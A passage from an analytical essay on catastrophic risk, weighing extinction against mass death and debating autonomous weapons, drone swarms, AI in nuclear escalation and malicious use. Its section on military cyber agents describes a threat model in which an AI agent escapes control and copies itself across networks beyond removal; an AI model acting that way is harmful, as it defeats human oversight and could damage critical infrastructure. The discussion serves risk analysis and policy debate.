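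Writers who disagree about much else tend to think $q$ is low. Bostrom expects people would eventually rebuild civilisation even after a complete collapse, and says anyone who predicts a permanent collapse should explain why recovery would not happen. Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward*, also says civilisation would probably recover from Parfit's 99 percent war.

Simple arithmetic supports them. A war that killed 99 percent of people today would leave about 82 million. The population would return to its old size in about 460 years if it grew by 1 percent a year, or about 4,600 years at 0.1 percent. Both delays are very short compared with a billion years.

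The arithmetic assumes that the population would grow. For most of history people wanted more children than they could feed, so numbers rose whenever food allowed. In today's rich societies food is plentiful, but fertility has fallen below replacement. A ruined world might well return to the older pattern, which would favour recovery, but a world that lost a billion people and stayed rich might not. A full rebound could therefore be a safer assumption after a near-total collapse than after a smaller disaster.

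The EA Forum post *Irrecoverable collapse* questions the assumption that civilisation would recover from a collapse, which it traces to Parfit. It defines a collapse as irrecoverable if population, science, technology and industry never return to their earlier levels. Such a world could still contain many people for a very long time, but it would never have the enormous populations of digital minds or space settlers that make up most of Bostrom's larger estimate. Recovery might also produce a worse civilisation than the one it replaced. Shulman and Thornley mention this possibility as a reason a longtermist might care more about nuclear war than its direct extinction risk suggests.

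According to Shulman and Thornley, Ord puts the probability of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5 percent and the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1 percent. These estimates imply that $q$, the chance that such a war would permanently destroy humanity's potential, is roughly 1 in 50. A reader who thought it was 1 in 5 would have to put the existential risk from nuclear war ten times higher. There is no record of a global industrial civilisation collapsing, so it is hard to see what evidence could settle the value of $q$. Such an uncertain estimate seems a weak basis for sharply separating extinction from all other catastrophes, even if the people who do so are probably right that recovery is more likely than not.

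### Whether future people count

Some philosophers reject the argument at an earlier step. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and people who are never born lose nothing. Extinction is then only slightly worse than a war that kills 99 percent of people. The larger difference is between peace and that war, which is what Parfit says most people believe.

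Parfit replies that such views can't explain why some obviously wrong choices are wrong. Suppose a country chooses a risky energy policy that causes a disaster centuries later. The policy also changes where people live and whom they marry, and so, after a few generations, who exists. The victims would never have been born without it, and if their lives were worth living until the disaster, the policy wasn't worse for them. Most people still think choosing it was wrong. Parfit argues that to explain why, we need a principle about the quality and quantity of lives that isn't about harm to particular people. Parfit never found a satisfactory one, so each side has an objection that the other cannot fully answer.

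In a reply quoted in *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics*, Ord accepts that, under some theories, future generations give us no reason to prevent extinction. But Ord says nearly all of these theories give great weight to sparing future people from a permanent collapse, because those people would exist and live badly. Most things that threaten extinction also threaten collapse, so the choice of theory makes little practical difference.

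Aird (2021), who wrote that post, thinks Ord overstates this. A collapsed civilisation might soon recover or die out, so few generations would live in the ruins. And people who think it is bad to create miserable lives, but not good to create happy ones, might not mind a permanent collapse much if life after it were still worth living. Aird's objection seems strongest for loss of control that ends in sudden extinction, since no one would be left to live in a collapsed world. On a strict person-affecting view, such an event is as bad as 8.2 billion deaths, which makes it the worst disaster but not a different kind of disaster.

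*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) raises another doubt, arguing that we may know little or nothing about whether the long-term future will contain more good than bad. If this ignorance is deep enough, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than certain global health charities. A less extreme sceptic would only discount the future's value, and with $10^{16}$ lives at stake, even a heavy discount leaves a great deal of value.

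### Thorstad's case that the value is overstated

David Thorstad's objections are harder to dismiss as a difference in values, because he grants that future people count fully and that more happy lives are better. He argues that the calculations still go wrong, mainly because humanity has to survive every later century as well as this one.

If the risk of extinction is $r$ in each century, the chance of surviving $N$ centuries is $(1-r)^N$, and the expected number of further centuries is $(1-r)/r$. Thorstad notes that many longtermists, who prioritize the long-term future, put the risk for this century at 15 to 20 percent. If the risk stayed at 20 percent, humanity could expect four more centuries. At the billion lives per century that Bostrom assumed, his figure of $10^{16}$ lives would fall to about 4 billion.

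Suppose people now reduce this century's risk by a fraction $f$, from $r$ to $(1-f)r$, and later risks stay the same. The gain in expected centuries is

$$\frac{1-(1-f)r}{r} - \frac{1-r}{r} = f$$

Removing all of this century's risk ($f=1$) adds just one century. Cutting the risk by one percentage point adds $0.01/r$ centuries, which is a full century if the permanent risk is 1 percent but only five years if it is 20 percent. Thorstad concludes, counterintuitively, that believing the risk is high weakens the case for reducing it, because if humanity survives this century it will probably go extinct in one of the next few.

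Thorstad's assumptions make biosecurity spending look much less cost-effective. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie modelled a $250 billion programme that lowers the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 percent of its starting value. By one of their methods, it cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad assumes a 20 percent background risk and a programme that helps only in this century, which raises the cost to between $35,000 and $100,000. With a 1 percent background risk, it is $1,800 to $5,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100. Many governments would still pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, so the corrected figures weaken the case for donors more than for public spending.

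The usual reply is that risk will not stay constant. Ord thinks humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and can become "the kind of society that will never pose such risks to itself again". If the risk is 20 percent this century and then falls to 1 in 100,000 per century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds 1,000 expected centuries, instead of the five years it would add if risk stayed at 20 percent. Thorstad accepts that such a fall would restore the case but doubts it will happen, partly because each generation would have to keep risk extremely low for the benefit of people it will never meet, and has few ways to bind its successors.

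Even a 1 percent chance that Ord's hypothesis is true contributes ten expected centuries, 200 times the gain under constant risk. Likewise, a 1 percent chance of $10^{16}$ future lives is worth far more in expectation than a near-certainty of 25 billion. On a related point, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving a full billion years.

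More recently, in the forum thread *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, Trammell (2025) wrote that others had refuted every important argument in Thorstad's papers on this subject before Thorstad wrote them. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, also rejects the corrections but calls Thorstad's objections thoughtful. Trammell's verdict seems too harsh. Ord's hypothesis was in print before Thorstad's 2023 paper, which discusses it, but the paper shows how much depends on that one hypothesis. Anyone who argues from expected value that extinction is far worse than mass death now has to defend some chance of a long and safe future.

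### Tiny probabilities and uncertain ones

The replies to Thorstad rely on giving weight to unlikely but enormous futures, and many people distrust this way of making decisions. By Bostrom's arithmetic, lowering the risk of extinction by $10^{-8}$ is worth a hundred times as much as certainly saving 1 million people, although the reduction would almost certainly save nobody. With $10^{52}$ future lives, an even smaller reduction could outweigh saving the million. Some philosophers conclude that we should ignore very small probabilities or be averse to risk, and Thorstad lists several of them as natural allies.

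Defenders can answer that these risks are not tiny. Ord puts the existential risk over the next century at 10 percent from AI and about 3 percent from engineered pandemics. A government programme that cut either risk by a tenth would have a better chance of preventing catastrophe than most safety regulations have of saving any particular person. This answer is weaker for a single donor, whose grant may have a one in a billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. A rule against acting on chances below one in a million would still allow large public programmes but rule out much of what small funders do.

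The probabilities are also guesses. Bostrom accepts that no rigorous method can produce precise figures for speculative technologies, but replies that being hard to measure does not make a risk negligible. Reassuring estimates may also be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster if it does. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, or ten thousand times the original estimate. This argument works only for estimates very close to zero, since an estimate of 10 percent could easily be too high.

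Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the field's existing methods are not yet fit for purpose and may even increase harm. They point to vague definitions, poor handling of uncertainty, a narrow range of values, and the danger of taking exceptional measures in response to exceptional threats.

How much this matters depends on whose lives count. If only living people count, a tenfold error in the probability of extinction is enough to move extinction far below the war in the invented example. Someone who counts $10^{16}$ future lives and expects full recovery from the war would rank extinction first until its probability fell below about 1 in 100 million. Longtermists may see this as evidence that their ranking is robust. Critics can reasonably object that no realistic evidence could change it.

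### The case from people alive today

Shulman and Thornley avoid most of these disputes by leaving out future generations. They ask what the US government should spend to protect its own citizens if it used the cost-benefit analysis it applies to road safety and pollution. Their threshold for a global catastrophe is 5 billion deaths.

Using Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics, plus his 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war, they get a combined risk of at least 17 percent over a century, or about 1.85 percent over a decade. The average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They then propose a package of measures that they think would lower the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points:

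| Step | Shulman and Thornley's figure |
|---|---|
| Reduction in the risk of catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points |
| Chance that a given American dies if one happens | At least 5 in 9 |
| American lives saved in expectation | At least 181,500 |
| Value at 7 million dollars per life | 1.27 trillion dollars |
| Value if the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounted at 7% a year | 646 billion dollars |
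| Cost of the package | Less than 400 billion dollars |

About 80 percent of the benefit, or 517 billion dollars, goes to Americans already alive, so the package's benefits exceed its costs even if only those people are counted. The 7 million dollars is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for the value of a life. With the department's main figure of 11.8 million dollars, a 3 percent discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

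The estimated reduction in risk is the weak point of Shulman and Thornley's argument, because it rests on judgement rather than measurement. They defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them, which they call a low bar. On their most cautious assumptions, the package's costs exceed its benefits if the true reduction is below about 0.06 percentage points.

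The case for pandemic measures is an exception because it doesn't depend on guesses about unprecedented events. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at 16 trillion dollars. At that cost, lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to 32 billion dollars a year, which is more than the pandemic measures in the package cost. Those measures account for about 94 percent of the itemised costs, while AI safety and governance and the nuclear measures each get at most 10 billion dollars over the decade. The argument therefore mostly supports spending on biosecurity, which would help against malicious use of AI whether or not an attack could ever cause extinction.

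Even if we count only people alive today, some mass-casualty risks matter more than others. A 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 5 billion people saves 5 million lives in expectation, while a 10-percentage-point reduction in the chance of an attack that would kill 1 million saves 100,000. The smaller attack deserves priority only if preventing it is much cheaper or more certain, or if the same work also prevents larger ones.

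The ranking near the top does change. Nuclear war rises because it could kill billions of living people, even though Ord thinks it very unlikely to end humanity's future. AI and engineered pandemics stay high on both approaches. Refuges, meant to let a few survivors restart civilisation, lose almost all their priority because they would save only a small share of the people alive. Shulman and Thornley would still let governments fund refuges if citizens were willing to pay out of concern for the future, and calculate that $5 per American per year would raise $1.65 billion.

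They argue that a government following this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that put future generations first, because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and further measures reduce the risk by less. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer research that halves the chance of such an outbreak cuts the total risk by half a percentage point. If an early-warning system has already halved the chance that an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, the same research cuts the total risk by only a quarter of a point.

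This may well be true of a government that has funded the whole package. But a foundation that can afford only one programme still has to decide whether nuclear war or loss of control comes first. For military AI, the package includes a commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command systems but no limits on autonomous weapons. Whether such limits would pass the same test depends on how many people the weapons could kill, directly or by making a larger war more likely.

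## Arguments about how many people autonomous weapons and malicious use could kill

The direct argument for treating autonomous weapons as a mass-casualty risk is that they could kill many people without many soldiers. Rifles need people to fire them and tanks need crews, so an army that wants to kill ten times as many people needs roughly ten times as many soldiers. A weapon that finds its own targets removes that limit. Aguirre therefore counts some anti-personnel autonomous weapons as weapons of mass destruction, which he defines as weapons that let one person directly kill many people with very little help from others.

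This definition has no minimum number of deaths, so a swarm of small drones that killed 1,000 people on one person's orders would qualify, as would one that killed a million. Someone can accept Aguirre's label and still rank these weapons far below pandemics and nuclear war.

### The cost comparison with nuclear weapons

Aguirre thinks factories could plausibly make small lethal drones for $100 each. If half of them killed someone, each death would cost $200, which he doubles to $400 to allow for delivery. Killing 100,000 people would then cost $40 million. For comparison, he cites an estimate that a 100-kiloton nuclear strike on central San Francisco would kill about 200,000 people. A warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, after a development programme costing billions. Aguirre concludes that the drones would be just as cost-effective to make and use as nuclear weapons, and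 far cheaper to develop.

A nuclear strike that cost 80 million dollars and killed 200,000 people would cost 400 dollars per death, the same as the drones. *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, 2022) collects estimates of what nuclear weapons cost, and most are below 80 million dollars. An American B61 bomb costs about 4.9 million dollars, a Minuteman III missile with three warheads about 48.5 million, and a North Korean warhead between 18 and 53 million. A state that already has nuclear weapons would therefore save no money by using drones instead. Maas and colleagues think the difference is not dramatic, though, and that drones could attract states that cannot obtain fissile material.

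The drone figure also depends heavily on the guess that half of them would kill. The first row below is Aguirre's estimate, and the other two use invented values:

| Price per drone | Share that kill someone | Drones needed for 100,000 deaths | Total cost, with delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars | 50% | 200,000 | 40 million dollars |
| 100 dollars | 5% | 2 million | 400 million dollars |
| 500 dollars | 5% | 2 million | 2 billion dollars |

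In the last row the attack costs fifty times Aguirre's figure. A medium-sized state could still afford that, but hardly any terrorist group could.

Aguirre's second argument does not depend on price. Autonomous weapons could leave buildings standing and select victims by uniform, ethnicity or individual identity, whereas nuclear weapons destroy territory the attacker might want and kill everyone in it. He expects this to make leaders more willing to use autonomous weapons, because they could tell themselves that the victims deserved it. Bogosian replies that states go to war over national interests and historically haven't become much more willing to do so as their weapons have become more precise. That reply seems fair for wars between states, but weaker for a government that wants to kill a minority within its own borders. Maas and colleagues list genocide and mass repression among the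 cases that researchers have studied too little.

### Bogosian's objections and Aguirre's answers

Bogosian gives several reasons to expect a mass drone attack on civilians to kill far fewer people than Aguirre's arithmetic implies. The cheapest small drones fly only about 100 metres. Consumer models that fly several kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, and a weapon would also have to carry an explosive charge and a computer. Most people are indoors or in vehicles at any given moment, and the first explosions would warn the rest. The drones would also soon run out of power. In a long war, people would adapt by staying inside and putting up simple coverings, and cities could install defences no more complicated than the drones.

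Bogosian also doubts that a terrorist group could get enough of these drones. Producing hundreds of thousands of autonomous killing machines would be a large industrial undertaking, and he finds it unrealistic that an army would build them and then lose them to terrorists. Three years after campaigners began warning that such drones were cheap and feasible, he found nobody publicly developing them.

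Aguirre answered that nuclear war has not happened either, but the risk is still real. He pointed to Turkey's Kargu drones as evidence that states find such weapons useful. He thought Bogosian had assumed that attackers would improve little while defenders protected every vulnerable place, and that even this outcome would heavily burden ordinary life. Bogosian replied that anyone who imagines better attacks should also imagine better defences, and that he didn't expect enormous destruction even if nobody prepared.

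Aguirre and Bogosian disagree less about terrorists than it first appears. Aguirre agreed that for attacks with more than 1,000 casualties, the far greater danger comes from smaller states making or buying the weapons. He added that manufacturers export drones to many conflict regions and that states have passed weapons to armed groups before. The dispute is therefore mainly about small states, for which Bogosian's point about industrial scale is much weaker.

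### The "Slaughterbots" debate

A similar argument had already taken place in public. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny drones recognise faces and kill people with explosive charges. Paul Scharre, who led the working group behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, called it "very much science fiction" in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, the think tank where Scharre works.) According to Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), which quotes the article at length, Scharre thought the film needed four doubtful assumptions:

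- Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them will exist.
- Governments will fail to keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists will be able to carry out large coordinated attacks.

Scharre did not deny that the technology existed, and he thought nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. But he expected countermeasures, and said something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film.

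Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who appears in the film, told Breaking Defense (2019) that full autonomy "creates cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction". The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces part of an earlier article in which Russell, Aguirre and two colleagues replied to Scharre. They said that armed micro-drones such as the American Switchblade were already in mass production, although a human still had to guide each one. They expected production to rise dramatically once a single operator could launch thousands. They also estimated that the Islamic State's 2015 budget of about $2 billion could have bought millions of such weapons on a black market.

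They cited the Blitz against Scharre's confidence in defences. After 40,000 German bomber sorties, British countermeasures were at most 1.5 percent effective, which shows that a country can fail to protect itself for months even when its survival is at stake. However, the Blitz killed a little over 40,000 civilians, or about one per sortie, so an attack may kill far fewer people than the number of weapons would suggest, even when the defence fails almost completely.

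Scharre later wrote, in a piece excerpted by CNAS (2018), that the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible but disagreed about the likely political and institutional response. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), he predicted that armed groups would launch larger and more autonomous drone attacks, but probably never on a scale that justified the term "weapons of mass destruction".

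The same disagreement later continued in the comments on *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Sceptics argued that terrorists already have simpler ways to kill crowds, and that large secret projects tend to attract intelligence services' attention. Supporters replied that attackers can concentrate their drones in one place while defenders have to cover everywhere. One commenter thought the most likely buyers were weak states that wanted a deterrent against stronger neighbours. The post's author accepted that terrorists would not be the first to get these weapons, but feared that once many states had them, small regional wars could suddenly become extremely deadly.

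### An upper limit for drone swarms

Maas and colleagues tested these claims against an explicit threshold. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least 1 million people across several regions of the world, within minutes to a few years. They conclude that autonomous weapons alone are unlikely to reach that threshold in the near future.

The supply of drones was one of their main reasons. At Aguirre's 50 percent success rate, killing 1 million people would take 2 million drones, and at 5 percent it would take 20 million. Maas and colleagues cite a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. But people bought about 5 million consumer drones in 2020, so the civilian industry could in principle make enough if it switched entirely to weapons.

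The drone forecast behind this part of their case was too low. Scharre has since told 80,000 Hours that tens of thousands of drones, mostly under remote control, were on the front lines in Ukraine. That is many more armed drones in one war than the forecast had allowed for the whole world. A shortage of drones is therefore no longer a strong reason to expect small attacks.

The arguments about limits on delivery and lethality are stronger. Very small drones have little power, range or payload. Larger ones could each kill more people, but the supply of explosives would then limit how many could be armed. Maas and colleagues also cite the analyst Zachary Kallenborn, who thinks swarms could do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki but are unlikely to match most larger nuclear weapons. The Hiroshima bomb killed at least 140,000 people and the Nagasaki bomb 74,000. Alexey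 Turchin, who has studied the most extreme scenarios, thinks swarms could become a catastrophic risk only if several conditions were all met, including drones that cost less than a dollar, defences that lagged behind, and armies that planned to use swarms for attack. Even then, he thinks they would be unlikely to threaten human extinction.

An attack that killed tens of thousands of people in one city therefore seems possible for a state, and perhaps for a state-backed armed group. Killing millions of people directly would require a long campaign by a major power, which could already kill that many by other means.

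### How autonomous weapons could start or widen a war

The larger estimates of deaths come from scenarios in which conflict escalates. *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, a guest essay in IEEE Spectrum, argues that moral and legal questions have drawn attention away from the danger of war itself. Military AI might make a large war more likely in several ways, some of which have little to do with weapons that pick their own targets.

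Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) make a political argument in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. They expect autonomous weapons to lead to more wars, even if the weapons obey the laws of war and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. Their reason is that a government that loses machines instead of soldiers faces less opposition at home. A strong country could invade a weak one more easily, and the weak one, unable to inflict casualties on the battlefield, might turn to terrorism. Two equally strong countries might risk more small clashes, any of which could escalate. Better weapons would make the problem worse. If automation cut the deaths in each war by a quarter, a one-third increase in the number of wars would cancel the gain.

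Bogosian examined this argument in an earlier post. If governments minded losing machines as much as losing soldiers, he wrote, automation would not make war more attractive. He calculated that, with civilians making up half of all war deaths, robots would raise total casualties only if the difference between losing soldiers and losing equivalent machines made up more than a third of the total downside of war, as governments see it. He thought casualties could rise or fall, with worse results in foreign interventions than in wars of national defence. He also pointed out that remotely controlled vehicles spare soldiers just as well, so a ban on autonomy would leave the incentive in place. Aguirre largely agrees on this last point for the United States.

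Scharre dismissed the *Slaughterbots* scenario, but he takes the danger from the speed of autonomous weapons seriously. In the 80,000 Hours interview he compares it to stock markets, where trading programs sometimes react to one another so fast that prices collapse before anyone can intervene. Exchanges can suspend trading, but two armies at war have no equivalent authority to stop them. He fears a "flash war", and a race in which each side hands more decisions to machines because the other side has done so. He also isn't sure that a machine could act sensibly on an order such as "defend yourself, but don't start a war", as an officer can.

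Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of an autonomous patrol on a tense border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back. They add that the danger can begin before anyone deploys a weapon, because governments that cannot judge how good a rival's systems are may overspend to be safe, and may even look for a conflict in which to test their own.

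Bogosian answers that armies will give machines such decisions only when the machines are at least as good as people at avoiding mistakes. Bogosian also argues that a clash between machines should be easier to settle, because a state can pay compensation for a wrecked machine but cannot replace dead soldiers. The second point is good, and it applies directly to the border example if the patrol fires on another machine. The first is less convincing. Rivals do not test their weapons together, so an army can test its own system thoroughly and still not know how it will behave against an enemy system.

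People may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output over other evidence or their own judgement. The usual counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a new early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov knew that new systems often fail, and he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. Ground radar showed nothing. He later put the odds of a real attack at about even, but he told his superiors that the alarm was a malfunction. An officer used to relying on a system that was usually right might have reported an attack.

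### AI and nuclear weapons

Maas and colleagues consider the meeting of AI and nuclear weapons much more likely to cause a global catastrophe than drone swarms. They use a classification by the researcher James Johnson that separates four ways in which a crisis could turn nuclear:

| Type of escalation | What happens | How AI could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | A state attacks because it expects to gain | Better tracking of submarines persuades it that a first strike would work |
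| Inadvertent | A state acts on false information | A warning system reports an attack that is not happening |
| Catalytic | A third party provokes two nuclear states | Fabricated evidence or a cyberattack makes each suspect the other |
| Accidental | A launch occurs without a deliberate and informed decision | Errors by people and machines compound one another |

None of these requires an autonomous weapon as the ICRC defines the term. A submarine-tracking drone, for example, may carry no weapon. Anyone who prioritizes autonomous weapons because of the risk of nuclear war therefore needs to explain why limiting those weapons would help more than limiting AI in warning systems, cyber operations and surveillance.

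Few states seem interested in letting a machine order a nuclear launch. Senior American defence officials have ruled it out, and Maas and colleagues found no sign that China's military AI programmes were aiming for it. Maas and colleagues worry more about indirect effects, such as shorter decision times or an attack on ordinary military computers that the victim mistakes for an attack on its nuclear command.

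AI could also make nuclear war less likely. Scharre thinks there is a legitimate case for using it to detect launches more reliably and give leaders more than the few minutes they now have to decide. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* likewise suggests that better detection could prevent false alarms like the one Petrov faced, and says it is uncertain whether AI will substantially raise the risk of war in the short term. The mechanisms by which AI could raise or lower the risk are plausible, but nobody has measured their relative size, and experiments with simulated crises test only a few of them.

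### Risk factors

A war that killed a billion people would probably not end humanity, but it could make other disasters more likely. Governments at war might abandon safety rules for AI, build new biological weapons or stop cooperating against pandemics. Great-power war is therefore a leading example of what Ord, in *The Precipice*, calls a risk factor. One can measure its contribution by comparing the total existential risk with and without it:

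$$\text{contribution} = P(\text{catastrophe}) - P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{no great-power war})$$

80,000 Hours estimates a 1 in 3 chance of a great-power war before 2050. If existential risk over the same period were 1 percent without such a war and 3 percent with one (both figures are invented), the total risk would be about 1.67 percent, including 0.67 percentage points from the possibility of war. If autonomous weapons raised the chance of war by a tenth, from 33.3 to 36.7 percent, they would add about 0.067 percentage points of existential risk, or 1 chance in 1,500. Among people alive today, that is an expected loss of about 5.5 million lives, far more than the direct toll in most drone scenarios.

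But the idea of a risk factor is broad enough to include hypersonic missiles, trade disputes and bad diplomacy, which might also raise the chance of great-power war. Bogosian asks campaigners to compare autonomous weapons with other new military technologies, such as hypersonic missiles and AI-enabled cyber weapons, before giving autonomous weapons special priority. Aguirre agrees that other technologies deserve more attention but does not offer a comparison.

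### Soldiers saved and the added risk of nuclear war

If autonomous weapons save soldiers but make nuclear war more likely, one can work out how much extra risk would cancel the benefit. Bogosian put the saving at about 650,000 lives over three decades. For a nuclear war that kills $D$ people,

$$\text{break-even rise in probability} = \frac{650{,}000}{D}$$

With 1 billion deaths, the break-even rise is 0.065 percentage points. If the saving were twice as large, the break-even rise would be 0.13 percentage points, which is still very small.

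Aguirre expresses the added risk as a proportion of the existing risk, so the result also depends on the baseline. The rows below cover his ranges for the probability and death toll of a nuclear war, with the break-even point in the same proportional terms:

| Chance of nuclear war over a few decades | Deaths if it happens | Proportional rise that cancels the saving | Net effect if the chance rises by a tenth |
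|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 billion | 13% | 150,000 lives saved |
| 5% | 1 billion | 1.3% | 4.35 million lives lost |
| 10% | 4 billion | 0.16% | About 39 million lives lost |
| 20% | 7 billion | 0.05% | About 139 million lives lost |

The third row uses the midpoints that Bogosian suggested later in the exchange. All four rows assume that autonomous weapons raise the risk of nuclear war. If they lowered it by a tenth instead, as Bogosian's argument about wrecked machines might suggest, the second row would show 5.65 million lives saved. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 5 percent, the war would kill 1 billion people, and autonomous weapons would either raise or lower its probability by a tenth. For someone more than about 56.5 percent confident that the risk would rise, the expected increase in deaths from nuclear war exceeds the number of soldiers saved. With the midpoints in the third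 row, that threshold falls to 50.8 percent, so the number of soldiers saved hardly affects the answer, which depends mostly on whether a rise is more likely than a fall.

The case for a rise seems somewhat stronger to me than the case for a fall, though the mechanisms behind both are untested. Unpredictable encounters between machines and weaker political constraints both make a rise more likely, while the calming effect depends on no people being killed.

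Aguirre and Bogosian acknowledge that people have a poor record of predicting what new military technology will do. Aguirre sees this as a reason for caution, while Bogosian sees it as a reason to examine claims about escalation more carefully before acting on them.

A treaty would also reduce only some of the risks if armies replaced the banned weapons with remotely controlled ones. The risks from machine speed and unpredictability would fall, but war would still be politically easier to wage.

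### Military cyber agents

Drones and missiles need fuel, ammunition and maintenance. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that a physical weapon that escaped human control would soon run out of supplies, so the result would resemble an industrial accident more than a catastrophe. Software can copy itself, so it isn't limited in this way.

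One concern is AI agents that armies build to plan and carry out cyberattacks without supervision. States would probably aim these agents at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because the threat of civilian suffering gives a state leverage over its enemy. Smaller powers might want an agent that retaliates automatically if an attack destroys their government. Rivalry would push states to deploy these agents before testing them properly. If an agent escaped and spread copies of itself across many networks, defenders could never be sure they had removed every copy.

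When Dubber and Lazar wrote, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent, and they considered independent decision-making the weakest of the capabilities it would need. Simulated network break-ins by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in 2026 suggest that this capability has since improved.

They discuss three objections. The first is that autonomous agents are too fragile. They reply that computer networks follow strict protocols and are easier to interpret than a battlefield, and that the simple worms WannaCry and NotPetya did more than 14 billion dollars of damage in 2017 without adapting. The second is that defenders would notice large AI models moving between computers. They answer that thieves have repeatedly taken hundreds of gigabytes of data unseen. The third is that a ban would work, which they doubt because states could not verify it without revealing the software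 flaws that make their cyber weapons valuable.

These replies support the claim that an escaped agent could persist and do great economic damage. They provide much less evidence about deaths, which Dubber and Lazar do not estimate. Dubber and Lazar use a definition of catastrophe that places the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, near the lower end. To kill that many, an agent would have to keep essential services down for a long time over a wide area. The remedies they propose, such as manual controls and separate networks, would shorten the failures even if nobody removed the agent.

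### Ceilings for malicious use

The worst outcomes that authors claim for malicious use vary enormously with the means of attack:

| Means of attack | Highest toll that authors consider plausible | Main limit on deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Drone swarms | Comparable to Hiroshima; Maas and colleagues doubt 1 million | Number of weapons, delivery and shelter |
| Chemical weapons | No agreed figure | Amount of the substance released |
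| Cyberattacks | Catastrophic for Dubber and Lazar, but far short of extinction for 80,000 Hours | Repairs and manual operation |
| Engineered pathogens | Human extinction | Immunity, isolation and public health measures |

A chemical agent does not reproduce, so a larger attack needs more of it, just as a larger drone attack needs more drones. Some researchers worry that drones could deliver chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Maas and colleagues think such attacks are unlikely to reach a global scale, but say this depends on how potent the weapons are. Bogosian points out that missiles and aircraft can deliver the same weapons, so drones add little to the maximum death toll.

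80,000 Hours thinks that even the most damaging cyberattack would not come close to causing extinction by itself. But an attack could contribute to extinction, for example by provoking a nuclear launch or giving a group access to information about biological weapons.

Pathogens are different because the victims spread the harm. If 100 people are infected and each infects two others, who each infect two more, the twentieth round alone contains more than 100 million infections. The attacker needs no more material or helpers to reach those millions than to infect the first 100. This is the main reason many authors regard engineered pathogens as the one kind of malicious use that could plausibly cause extinction directly. 80,000 Hours is most concerned about them for the same reason, and adds that an engineered disease could be both more infectious and more lethal than natural ones.

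The arithmetic overstates what a real epidemic would do. People stay at home when they see others dying, survivors become immune, and governments close borders and develop vaccines. Extinction would also require the disease to reach isolated communities and leave too few survivors anywhere for the population to recover. The claim that a pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that one could kill everyone, and hundreds of millions of deaths would be a global catastrophe by almost any definition.

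### States and non-state groups

States have the laboratories, staff and money to build the worst weapons, and several have run secret programmes to do so. But a government that released a contagious disease could not keep it from infecting its own citizens, and one that used any weapon of mass destruction would risk retaliation. The danger from states lies mostly in war, accidents and arms races. 80,000 Hours warns that new weapons could make a great-power war more likely to end in extinction, and that the mere belief that a rival has them could disrupt deterrence.

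A small group with an apocalyptic ideology may have no such restraint, but it usually lacks the skill. AI uplift matters most for such groups because, unlike states, they don't already employ experts. 80,000 Hours thinks it less likely that terrorists or rogue states will have access to AI capable of creating new weapons of mass destruction, because large companies and governments will probably control the most advanced systems. It lists three ways that control could fail: users could get around a model's safeguards, thieves could steal the model, or a developer could publish one that anyone can download and modify.

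A terrorist group might manage a small drone attack without help from advanced AI, but a very large one requires a factory, which intelligence services could detect. The size of an attack with a contagious pathogen depends much less on the size of the organisation behind it. A group too small to threaten a city with drones could threaten far more people with a disease if it overcame the technical obstacles.

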